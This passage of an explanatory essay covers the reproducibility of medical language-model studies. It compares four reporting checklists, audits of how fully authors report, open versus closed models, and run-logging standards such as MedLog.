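The dates of the announcement and the retirement are real, and the 131 days between submission and acceptance are the median that Koli and colleagues found. The team releases its code on the day it promised, but by then the model has been retired. For 38 days after publication, a second team can call Opus 4.5 but has to guess the details of the script. From June it has the script but can't run it on Opus 4.5 unless a cloud company still offers the model.

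What anyone can still check in June depends on what else the hospital team releases.

| Released in June 2027 | What a second team can do |
|---|---|
| Code | Compare the prompts, parser and exclusions with the paper, and run the script on its own notes with a newer model |
| Code and raw replies | Also recalculate the 90.5% and try other parsing rules |
| Code, raw replies, notes and the physicians' answers | Also check those answers and compare a newer model with Opus 4.5 note by note |

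Patient privacy may rule out the last option, or limit it to researchers who sign an agreement. The raw replies are easier to share, especially when each is a single word, but the team has to save them while the model is still running.

Suppose a second team finds a mistake in the code. The script cut every note off after 4,000 characters, and in 30 of the 200 notes the list of medicines came after that point. If the team has the raw replies, it can drop those 30 notes and recalculate the accuracy for the other 170, but it can't find out what Opus 4.5 would have answered given the complete notes. If the code had been published with the paper on 15 December, a reader could have spotted the mistake and the hospital team could have sent the 30 notes again before 22 January.

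## Reporting checklists and how far authors follow them

If the paper had given the full prompt, the parsing rule and the model settings, a second team would hardly have needed the hospital team's code while Opus 4.5 remained available. Medical papers about language models often omit these details. Since 2024, four groups have published checklists of what authors should report, and reviewers have begun to count how often authors report it.

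### Who wrote the checklists

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers almost any biomedical study that develops, adapts, prompts or evaluates a language model. It is based on TRIPOD, an older checklist for studies of models that diagnose or predict disease. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 items with 50 subitems, and authors answer only those that fit their study design and task.

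The group chose the items with the help of a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals separately and anonymously. The group invited 56 people, and 26 completed the single round in spring 2024. A two-day online meeting settled the disputed items. Gallifant and colleagues call the process expedited and acknowledge that it may have limited the range of opinions. They want a panel to review the checklist every three months.

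MI-CLEAR-LLM is shorter and applies to clinical studies that measure a model's accuracy. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2024) lists six items, mainly for people who test chatbots through a website. A later paper with the same title (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to eight categories that also cover APIs and models that researchers run themselves. Neither paper describes a Delphi survey or a vote. Three of the five original authors have edited radiology journals, including the *Korean Journal of Radiology*, which published both versions.

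CHART is for studies in which a chatbot summarises clinical evidence or gives health advice. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) reports that the group first reviewed 137 such studies. Fewer than 40% reported key details of how the researchers had queried the chatbot, such as the date or the number of chat sessions. The group then invited 1,043 people to rate possible items in two rounds, and 531 completed both. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, spent about 12 hours reducing 140 candidate items to 12 items with 39 subitems. Finally, researchers who had written earlier chatbot studies tried the draft on ten published papers.

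REFINE, the newest of the four, has 44 items for medical studies of language models and other large general-purpose models, including those that read images. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) describes two Delphi rounds with 54 experts from 16 countries. An item needed 75% support to stay, and all 39 draft items passed in the first round. About two-thirds of the contributors specialised in AI for radiology, and nobody outside the project tested the checklist before its release.

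The four groups overlap. Gary Collins helped write both TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, and Charles Kahn and Linda Moy contributed to both MI-CLEAR-LLM and REFINE. Agreement among the checklists is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it would be if the four groups were separate.

The minimum requirements of the *GUIDE-LLM checklist* for behavioural science include the model version, access date, temperature, seed, number of runs, exact prompts and scripts for calling the model.

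### What authors have to state

The table compares the four medical checklists on the details a second team needs most. The CHART column is based mainly on the diagram that authors fill in along with the checklist.

| Detail | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | CHART | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, version, last date of training | Name and version, ideally the minor version | Name, version identifier, date of release or last update | Name, version or API identifier, release date, training cutoff |
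| Access date | Date of the runs, for closed models | Date of access and queries, for closed models | Dates of first and repeat queries | Only if the release date is unavailable |
| Access route | API mentioned as an example | Website, API or own machine, with the reason | Subscription, API or other | Website or API, and where the model is hosted |
| Temperature and seed | Both, in most study designs | Temperature named, seed not | Neither, in the diagram | Both, with other sampling settings |
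| Number of runs | Consistency of outputs, but no number | Number, how answers were combined, agreement | Number of repeat queries and discrepancies | Number of attempts and variation between them |
| Prompts | How authors designed and chose them | Full text of representative prompts, ready to copy | Number, sources and who wrote them | Full text and version history |
| Code | Availability | Whole script, if feasible | Where to find it | Link, or the reason for not sharing |

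Checklists ask for the exact wording of prompts because small changes can alter a model's answers. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which a model assigned liver scans to risk categories. Changing "Calculate" to "Determine" in the prompt led to substantially different answers.

Each checklist has gaps that matter for closed models. Under REFINE, authors need to give the access date only if they can't find the model's release date. But readers can't tell from a release date whether a study ran during a fault, such as the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

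TRIPOD-LLM's subitem on temperature, seed and prompt engineering does not apply to the category for models tested within a clinical workflow, although these studies are the closest to patients. A study can belong to several categories, so a careful team will report these details anyway.

*Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed CHART form, includes an item on where readers can find the study data, the code and the "model parameters". CHART's glossary defines parameters as a model's weights or the settings used to tune it. This definition does not clearly cover temperature, and nobody outside the company that made a closed model can say where to find its weights.

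TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM and REFINE do not name the effort setting either. The settings they list are only examples, so authors can add it, but a team that works through the examples one by one may forget to report it.

### What authors have reported

Two reviews have compared published papers with these standards. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 studies published between November 2022 and June 2024 in clinical journals ranked in the top tenth of their field. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Chong Hyun Suh, who co-wrote MI-CLEAR-LLM, worked on both reviews.

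| Detail reported | Leading clinical journals (159 studies) | Radiology (246 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 100% | 100% |
| Version | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| Date of access or queries | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Access route | 52.8% | 25.2% |
| Full prompts | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Number of attempts | 15.7% | 22.8% |

The two figures for the version seem to contradict each other, probably because the reviewers counted different things. Suh and colleagues looked for the exact version, whereas Ko and colleagues do not state that condition and may have accepted "GPT-4". If so, Ko and colleagues' conclusion that readers can trace the specific models is too optimistic, since "GPT-4" covered several snapshots. The original MI-CLEAR-LLM allowed this reading because it specified only the "version". The 2025 update also recommends reporting the minor version, but only as an ideal.

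The figure for reporting prompts in the leading journals may also be too high, because Ko and colleagues counted any study that detailed at least one aspect of the exact wording. They split the checklist into 14 components. The median study met six, and the two best studies each met 11.

Authors most often left out details that they could have given in a sentence. In the leading journals, 134 of 159 studies did not state how many times they asked each question. Only 6.3% mentioned whether the model could search the web, which can turn a test of medical knowledge into a test of looking up answers.

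In radiology, 26% of the studies gave no prompt, and another 33% gave only examples. Few mentioned the temperature or a similar setting. The count is 41 studies (16.7%) in the review's abstract and a table, but 34 (13.8%) in its text.

More recent papers do not look much better at reporting model settings. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies from 2023 to 2025 in which a model recommended treatment for cancer patients. In 29 of them, researchers compared the model's advice with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists from several fields. Only three studies fully reported settings such as temperature, and the other 28 reported them partially. Prompts were better documented, with 23 studies giving enough detail for others to reuse them.

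Only nine of the 31 studies tested whether the model gave the same answer when asked again, and their results varied widely. In a study of 362 breast cancer patients, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when the researchers repeated the query. In a study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer every time. Readers of the other 22 studies can't tell how consistent the model's answers were.

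Konzmann and colleagues found no established rating scheme, so they devised their own, which nobody has validated. A study rated "partially reported" could be missing one setting or nearly all of them, so the number of studies with complete reporting, three, is more informative.

### Before and after the first checklist

Suh and colleagues also tested whether reporting had improved. They compared the radiology studies in their sample from before and after 25 July 2024, when the first version of TRIPOD-LLM appeared online.

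| Detail reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Access date | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Whether the team used an API | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Examples of prompts only | 25.8% | 40.2% |
| No prompts | 22.6% | 29.5% |

Only the fall in full prompts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the fall came from a shift towards giving examples instead, which 17 more studies did in the later group. The share of studies that gave no prompts rose by seven percentage points, which could be due to chance.

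These figures aren't evidence that the checklists failed, because most authors in the later group had probably submitted their papers before they could have seen one. The later period lasted 159 days, but at the median speeds Koli and colleagues found for medical journals, a paper takes about 320 days from submission to publication. MI-CLEAR-LLM did not appear until September 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the final TRIPOD-LLM on 8 January 2025, after the last paper in the review. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that ideally they would have sorted the papers by submission date.

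The review of leading journals has the same limitation, since it stops in June 2024, so both reviews describe how authors reported when they had no checklist to follow. To measure the effect of a checklist, somebody would have to compare papers submitted from 2025 onwards to journals that ask for one with papers submitted over the same period to similar journals that don't.

### Which journals ask for a checklist

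The *Korean Journal of Radiology* has made the clearest commitment to a reporting checklist. In 2024, Park, its editor-in-chief, and colleagues announced that the journal "will ask authors and/or reviewers" to use the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist when assessing papers on language models. They did not say that every author must submit a completed form, or that the journal will reject a paper with missing details.

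The groups behind TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE can only make recommendations to journals. Gallifant and colleagues encourage editors to link to TRIPOD-LLM in their instructions and to enforce its use during peer review. They also want funders to require a reporting plan in grant applications. The REFINE group proposes that journals include its checklist in their editorial policies. Neither group names a journal that has agreed to its recommendations.

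CHART has had the most prominent launch. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, an entry in an international collection of reporting guidelines, lists six journals that published it simultaneously:

- *Annals of Family Medicine*
- *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*
- *BMC Medicine*
- *BMJ Medicine*
- *British Journal of Surgery*
- *JAMA Network Open*

A journal can publish a reporting guideline without requiring authors to follow it, so the publication of TRIPOD-LLM in *Nature Medicine* did not by itself make the guideline mandatory there.

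Some authors use CHART anyway. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a 2026 study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, includes the completed checklist and reports the model identifiers, access routes and query dates. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which tested answers for patients with visual field defects, recorded these details during testing. This is better than filling in the checklist just before submission, when the exact date or snapshot may be impossible to recover. Still, authors who volunteer to use a checklist are probably more careful than most.

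If a checklist were required, someone would also need to check the answers. MI-CLEAR-LLM's form has the options "Yes", "No" and "NA" (not applicable), and REFINE adds "Partial". An author whose paper lacks half the details can therefore still complete either form by answering "No" for those items. CHART's form has a column for the page number, so an editor can find the information but still has to judge whether it is sufficient.

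### A model entry without a temperature

Suppose another hospital tested GPT-5, which accepts no temperature, on 200 of its own discharge notes in March 2026 and submitted its paper in July. The entry for the model could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 (OpenAI), closed, snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 |
| Access | OpenAI's own API; each note sent as a separate request |
| Dates of requests | 2 to 6 March 2026 |
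| Temperature | Not adjustable on this model; the script sent no value |
| Seed | Not set |
| Effort setting | Medium, set explicitly |
| Maximum reply length | 2,000 tokens, including reasoning |
| Web search and other tools | Off |
| Runs | Five per note, 1,000 requests in total; results averaged over runs |
| Variation between runs | Same label in 94% of pairs of runs; mean accuracy 90.1%, standard deviation 1.0 percentage point |
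| Unreadable replies | 14 of 1,000, counted as wrong |
| Prompt and script | Full text in the supplement |
| Last date of training | Not disclosed by OpenAI |
| Availability | OpenAI will shut down the snapshot on 11 December 2026 |

The wording of the temperature line is deliberate. "Not applicable" would leave readers unsure whether the team had tested the model through a website, where it could not have changed the setting. "Default" would suggest the team could have chosen another value. A second team also learns from this line to leave the setting out of its own script.

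Future reviewers who only count papers that give a temperature will mark this one as incomplete, and the share of papers that pass will fall as more authors test models that have no temperature setting. Reviewers could instead check whether authors report every setting the model accepts, including the effort level.

None of the four checklists requires the last line. OpenAI announced the shutdown in June, so the team already knew the date when it submitted the paper. The line lets a reviewer who wants another run ask for it before the shutdown.

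### Items that nobody outside the company can answer

Even with this entry, no one will be able to repeat the runs through OpenAI's API after 11 December. Better reporting would not have kept the Claude runs in McCalla and colleagues' eating-disorder study repeatable either.

Other items cover information that only the provider has. Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors give the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop the model. REFINE includes the model's architecture and a summary of its training data. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, authors disclose any overlap between the test cases and the model's training data.

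The checklist groups anticipated that some details would be unavailable. Gallifant and colleagues let authors who use an existing model state that its developer has not made the information available. Park and colleagues ask for the training cutoff only "when known", and REFINE asks for several technical details only if they are available. These exceptions are sensible, because authors would otherwise have to guess or leave the item blank. But an item that most authors answer with "not disclosed" doesn't help identify the model. Some details can remain undisclosed even when the weights are published. In one example that Park and colleagues reprint, researchers list the cutoff dates of Google's and Mistral's open models as undisclosed.

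Authors who don't know whether their test cases were in the model's training data can still report where the cases came from and whether and when anyone put them online. REFINE asks for a dataset's publication date because a dataset that was public before the training cutoff may have been part of the training data. A hospital that tests a model on its own notes can report that the notes have never left its records system except for the test. A team that used exam questions from a website can't rule out that the questions were in the training data.

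The audits don't separate gaps that authors could have filled from gaps that depended on the provider. Only 13.2% of the studies in leading journals clearly addressed whether the test data had been used in training or prompt development. Authors could always say whether they had used the test data to develop their prompts, but often couldn't say whether the provider had trained the model on it. The provider is therefore partly responsible for a low score on this item, while authors alone are responsible for not reporting the number of attempts.

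### Why report details that nobody can reuse?

Park and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that outsiders would find it extremely difficult to directly replicate results from commercial models, and they gave this as a reason to report more. Readers who can't run the test themselves depend on the paper to learn what the researchers tested and how.

The number of attempts shows why this matters even if nobody ever repeats the study. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of diagnosing each case correctly, and each run is independent. A team that asks about every case five times can choose among several ways of scoring the answers:

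| Scoring rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer only | 60% |
| Correct if at least three of five answers are right | 68% |
| Correct if at least one of five answers is right | 99% |

All of these rules appear in some form in medical studies. In one example in the 2025 update, researchers asked for three possible diagnoses five times and counted a case as correct if the right one appeared at all. This may suit a study of whether a model can suggest ideas to a radiologist, who can reject the wrong ones, but it would be misleading for a patient who asks once. A reader who sees only "99% accuracy" cannot tell which rule the authors used, and running the model again would not reveal it.

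Of the 51 radiology studies that repeated their queries, nine did not explain how they combined the answers. Park and colleagues add that if authors do not state the number of attempts, readers cannot rule out that the authors picked the most favourable run.

Reporting the model version and date also helps readers. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, a 2026 study that follows CHART, presents its findings as what the public websites returned during a defined period, not as a permanent ranking. A doctor who reads it two years later can see that the results may no longer apply, and reviewers who combine such studies can sort them by version and date.

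This is a good reason to fill in the checklists, although it has limits. Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM is not a tool for judging quality. A team can satisfy every applicable item by fully describing a poorly designed test that it ran only once.

A checklist's accuracy also depends on what authors know about their own work. The hospital team whose script cut its notes short could have completed any of the four checklists in good faith and still reported that the model had received every note in full. A reader could discover the mistake only from the script or from a record of the text the team sent.

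## Two proposed remedies: open models and complete run records

Some researchers want medical AI systems to routinely save every request and reply, which would have exposed the hospital team's mistake. Others would rather build on models with published weights, so that a second team can run the same model.

### The case for open models

Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert (2024), in *The path forward for large language models in medicine is open*, argue that medicine must use "transparent and controllable open-source models". Their argument is mainly about products. A company that builds a medical tool on an open model can control the model's safety and quality, and clinicians can hold the model to account. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* reports their regulatory argument that open models are the most viable route to approval as a medical device, partly because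 developers have more control over updates. Labonne worked for Liquid AI, which develops language models.

Researchers have since applied the argument to their own studies. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* tested commercial systems in neurology. It warns that their owners may silently update them after publication, and recommends open models so that others can verify the results. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) used only open models, partly because a team can keep them at a fixed version and partly for speed. Qwen2.5-32B processed 1,863 radiology reports in about an hour on the team's own hardware, while a commercial service's rate limits would have spread the job over several days. The MedPage Today opinion piece *Reproducibility in Medical AI* (2025) calls for open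 models, shared data and strong regulation.

Once a team has its own copy of an open model's weights, no company can withdraw or change them. Clinical trials would benefit most because they take so long. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions. Half gave no version, access date or other detail that would identify the exact model. The analysis took model names from titles and abstracts, so some of these trials may give the version in the full paper.

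Storing a model's weights does not keep the evidence current, though. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the average time from a model's release to the publication of a study rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. A hospital that could repeat a 2023 trial exactly would still learn only about a 2023 model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model.

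### What open weights leave unsolved

Two teams using the same weights can still get different replies, because hardware and batch size affect rounding unless the server uses batch-invariant inference. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires authors to state where the model ran, including the graphics processor for a local machine or the service tier for a cloud API. Authors also need to report any compression, because Qwen made different kinds of errors when Bellibatlu and colleagues switched it from four-bit to eight-bit weights.

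Many researchers use open models through a cloud service. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 open and 20 closed models and stressed that hospitals can run the open ones locally. But the researchers sent their requests to the developers' APIs or to Microsoft's Azure service, once per case. Another team can download the open models' weights but can't recreate the servers that produced the published answers.

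As Baltes and colleagues point out, developers who publish a model's weights often still keep its training data secret.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. The memory needed just to hold the weights is

gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 32 billion parameters at four bits each takes 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, takes 671 gigabytes at eight bits and needs a server with many expensive processors. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), open models on local hardware reproduced researchers' data preparation scripts fairly well, but the best ones needed high-end consumer machines. Closed services also have barriers, since some companies block users from certain countries, according to *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*.

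Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than running the model. A laboratory can keep 671 gigabytes of weights on an ordinary disk and rent processors for a few days if somebody questions a result.

### How far open models trail

Researchers might accept these drawbacks if open models were as good as closed ones. Several comparisons from 2026 show that the gap depends on the task. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 12 closed and 44 open models on medical tasks in many languages. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment. *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* tested choices about how to carry out a scan. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) counted safety violations by models that control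 a robot.

| Task | Figure compared | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual medical tasks | Accuracy of the best model | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Cancer treatment decisions | Accuracy of the best model | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Scan protocol, every detail right | Accuracy of the best model | 41.0% | 76.0% |
| Breast reports whose findings and conclusion conflict | Average accuracy | 58.6% | 61.0% |
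| Cancer-risk category from several types of breast ultrasound | Average accuracy | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Robot control | Median violation rate (lower is better) | 72.8% | 23.7% |

The first gap may be understated, because the GPT-5 models in that test ran at minimal reasoning effort. The gap for scan protocols is large partly because errors on single details accumulate. Open models were not far behind on single details. For example, the best open model scored 87.9% on the contrast phase and the best closed model scored 95.0%. But if a protocol has four details and a model gets each right 93% of the time, independently, it gets all four right 75% of the time. At 80% per detail, it gets all four right 41% of the time.

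Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between open and closed models on four of their seven tasks. On the other three, the open models were 8 to 10 percentage points behind. In the robot test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a violation rate of 93.3%, so the safety advantage is limited to newer closed models. *The humanitarian AI paradox* warns that an organisation that downloads and adapts an open model becomes responsible for testing its safety.

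Some open models also perform much better than the average open model. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 25.0%, compared with 18.3% for the closed Gemini 3 Pro. In *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), which tested models on questions about patient records, Google's open MedGemma 27B came close to much larger closed models. But the closed models' results changed less when the researchers reworded the prompt, so the exact wording may be even more important in studies of open models. All these tests predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 in September 2026, and the gap between open and closed models may have changed since.

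A gap of three points hardly matters when a team wants to show that language models can do a task at all, but a team trying to find the best result currently possible can't use a model that gets 41% of protocols right when another gets 76%.

### When the closed model is the subject

Some research questions are about a particular closed product. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, asked ChatGPT which patients would develop a dangerous shortage of blood flow in the days after a brain aneurysm had burst. They used the ChatGPT website because clinicians use it in practice, although they could not set a temperature or see a stable version identifier there. An open model would have been easier to preserve, but testing one would not have shown how well ChatGPT makes these predictions.

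A rule that allowed only open models would also exclude most of the existing work. Cheng and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies in which 87.7% of the models evaluated were closed. Science as a whole seems to be moving away from closed models faster than clinical research is. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), among papers that used a single model family, the share using GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

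Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 software-engineering researchers, take a middle position. They accept studies of closed models but ask authors to test an open model as a baseline and to archive the prompts and replies. An earlier check of software-engineering research had found 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied their code or data. Only five of the 18 had packages complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results.

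The group also distinguishes between the product a study tests and the instruments used to measure it. Testing a product that nobody can inspect is still a valid contribution, though its value falls as less of the product is visible to others. The instruments, however, must be fully disclosed. By this standard, a hospital may test ChatGPT, but a benchmark like HealthBench has a problem when its grader is a closed model.

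In the blood-thinner study, the first hospital reported 90% with a model that no longer exists, and a second hospital got 80% with a newer one. If both hospitals had also run the same open model as a baseline, comparing its results at the two sites could have helped explain the difference.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 90% (older model) | 80% (newer model) |
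| Open model, same weights | 84% | 74% |

The open model also lost ten points, although its weights had not changed, so the second hospital's notes are probably harder and the newer closed model is not necessarily worse than the old one. With 200 notes at each hospital, chance alone could explain a fall of up to about eight points. The comparison also assumes that harder notes affect both models about equally, which a team could check by looking at the notes each model got wrong.

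### Records instead of reruns

The 2025 preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues that medical AI should aim for auditability, because identical reruns of a language model are neither realistic nor especially useful. Under its proposal, institutions would log how people used a model, in more detail where the risk is higher, and journals such as *NEJM AI* would set rules for what authors must log, keep and share.

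The first part of this argument goes too far. Teams that run an open model with batch-invariant software can get identical replies, and a second team doesn't need identical replies to test whether it gets similar average accuracy. The preprint is more convincing about single outputs. Even if a model is perfectly repeatable, an investigator verifying one answer that a doctor relied on last year needs to know which model and version produced it, from what input and settings, and who oversaw its use.

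Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard format for such logs, called MedLog. Each call to a model, whether by a person or by software, creates one record with nine fields. They designed MedLog for routine care, so researchers who test a closed model would need to save further details. The last column lists suggestions.

| MedLog field | Contents | Worth adding in a study |
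|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, server, identifier, links to related calls | Run number and API version |
| Model | Model, version, links to its documentation | Service used, and the model that actually answered |
| User | Person or program that made the call | Version of the script |
| Target | Patient or other subject of the output | Case number in the test set |
| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and data | The complete request, with temperature, effort and length limit |
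| Artifacts | Retrieved documents, reasoning traces, uncertainty estimates | Token probabilities, if the provider supplies them |
| Outputs | What the clinician or patient sees | The raw reply before parsing, including refusals |
| Outcomes | Treatment given, or what happened to the patient | Reference answer and score |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Corrections made by hand, with reasons |

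Noori and colleagues tried MedLog at four sites in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States and collected more than three million records. Only the San Diego site used a language model, which answered questions about patients' charts for reports on sepsis care. The system ran each question several times and took a majority vote, so the log could be used to measure how consistent the answers were without any extra requests. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. Agreement was nearly perfect on facts recorded explicitly in the chart, such as whether a patient refused treatment, but fell to 86.4% on whether there was an infection.

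The Swiss log revealed a fault that repeating the original test would have missed. An intensive care unit in Bern used a model that warns of organ failure. Among patients who got worse within the next eight hours, the model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the last blood test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken the fall as a sign that the patient was improving. The developers had checked for this effect earlier and found it minor, but they had left out the time points with missing measurements, where it does the most harm.

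### What saved replies can prove

A log lets others redo the scoring and statistics and check whether the methods section is accurate. Cheng and colleagues report a temperature of zero for all calls, yet the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which do not accept that value on their developers' own APIs. The cloud service may have ignored the setting, and the saved requests and responses could help show whether it did.

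A complete log also lets readers detect selective reporting. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the true average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results can inflate a result far more, since GPT-4's sensitivity for depression depended heavily on the prompt.

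A run log works only if it includes the runs that the authors would prefer to leave out. MedLog writes its first entry when a call begins, so a record exists even if the model fails. It does this through a connection that can add entries but not read them. A research team could use the same design and deposit the log with a repository before scoring the answers. A folder of replies that the authors assemble after the analysis offers much less protection against omitted runs.

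A log contains only the model's answers to requests the team sent, so researchers can't use it to find out how the model would have answered about new patients or with a corrected prompt. If the team asked about each case only once, the log also doesn't show how often the model would have given a different answer to the same request.

### Transcripts that contain patient data

Ay and colleagues kept unusually thorough records. They collected 648 predictions for 216 patients, each at three points in the illness. They saved every chat as a dated PDF and as searchable text, and kept it in ChatGPT's archive. They also took screenshots showing the model's name and the computer's clock, and filmed a sample of the chats.

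They published the prompt in Turkish and English, the statistical code and a description of every variable. The patient data and transcripts are not public, but editors and reviewers can ask to see the transcripts, and other researchers can request the study data from the corresponding author. Without that data, readers can check the code for mistakes but can't recompute the main result, that ChatGPT predicted the complication about as well as two specialists.

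The transcripts matter because one investigator copied the results into the database by hand, and nobody checked the copies. Each prediction had eight values, so the investigator had to copy 5,184. If 1% were wrong, the database would contain about 52 errors. A reviewer with access to the transcripts could compare 100 randomly chosen ones with the database. If all 100 matched, the share of predictions with a copying error would very probably be below 3%.

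Baltes and colleagues observe that researchers can share conversations with a model more easily than interviews with people. This is often true in software engineering, but in medicine a prompt may describe a real patient. The Turkish unit treats only about 40 such patients a year, and its prompts included age, sex, other illnesses, the site of the aneurysm and laboratory values, so an acquaintance might recognise a patient even without a name. An open model on the hospital's own computers would have kept these details off OpenAI's servers, but the transcripts would still have been too sensitive to publish.

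ChatGPT's replies reveal little about who the patient is, because it had to answer in a fixed format with a risk category, two percentages and five short ratings. If the ethics committee agreed, the team could publish these values next to the patients' outcomes and the specialists' estimates, without the prompts. Anyone could then recalculate the comparison. Publishing free-text replies that repeat the patient's history wouldn't be safe.

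MedLog similarly lets a record refer to a clinical note instead of containing it, so the text stays in the hospital's system. An auditor with permission can look up the note later if the hospital has kept it and nobody has edited it. A digital fingerprint of the original text would reveal any change. MedLog also lets hospitals delete detailed records earlier than summaries. That saves storage in routine care, but a research team should keep the details because a reviewer may ask for them years later.

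Some institutions give approved researchers controlled access to sensitive data in secure computing environments, where they can analyse it but not take it away. *Agentic coding without the cloud* suggests running open models inside these environments. A second team could then run the original model on the original notes without any patient data leaving. If the study used a closed model, the team could normally only inspect the saved replies, because a sealed environment can't send notes to an outside company.

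Synthetic cases avoid the privacy problem. McCalla and colleagues could publish all their vignettes on eating disorders because the patients were invented. But in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers must carefully validate the quality and representativeness of synthetic records. A model that does well on tidy invented notes may do worse on real ones, which contain abbreviations and contradictions.

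Synthetic cases are more useful for checking the method. A team could run 20 invented patient records through the model along with the real ones and publish those 20 transcripts in full. While the model remains available, a second team could run the same 20 records and compare the replies before using its own patients' records. If the replies aren't similar, the prompt, the settings or the model has probably changed.

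### Which kind of reproducibility each remedy serves

| What the authors provide | Technical | Statistical | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, software, settings and test cases | Yes, though exact wording may require the same hardware and batch-invariant software | Yes, with new runs or new patients | Yes, and the old model remains available for comparison |
| A closed model plus an open baseline | After retirement, only for the baseline | After retirement, only for the baseline | Yes, and the baseline helps to separate harder cases from a weaker model |
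| A complete log of a closed model's runs | For the scoring and statistics, but not the replies | Only as far as the log contains repeated runs | Indirectly, by showing others exactly what to repeat |
| Prompt and statistical code, with patient data withheld | Only for people with access to the data | With new patients, while the same model is available | Yes, at another hospital or with another model |

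The last row describes the study of delayed cerebral ischemia. Another hospital can translate the published prompt, fill in its own patients' values and test whichever model its doctors use now. If its result differs from the original, the two teams will need the withheld transcripts to find out why.
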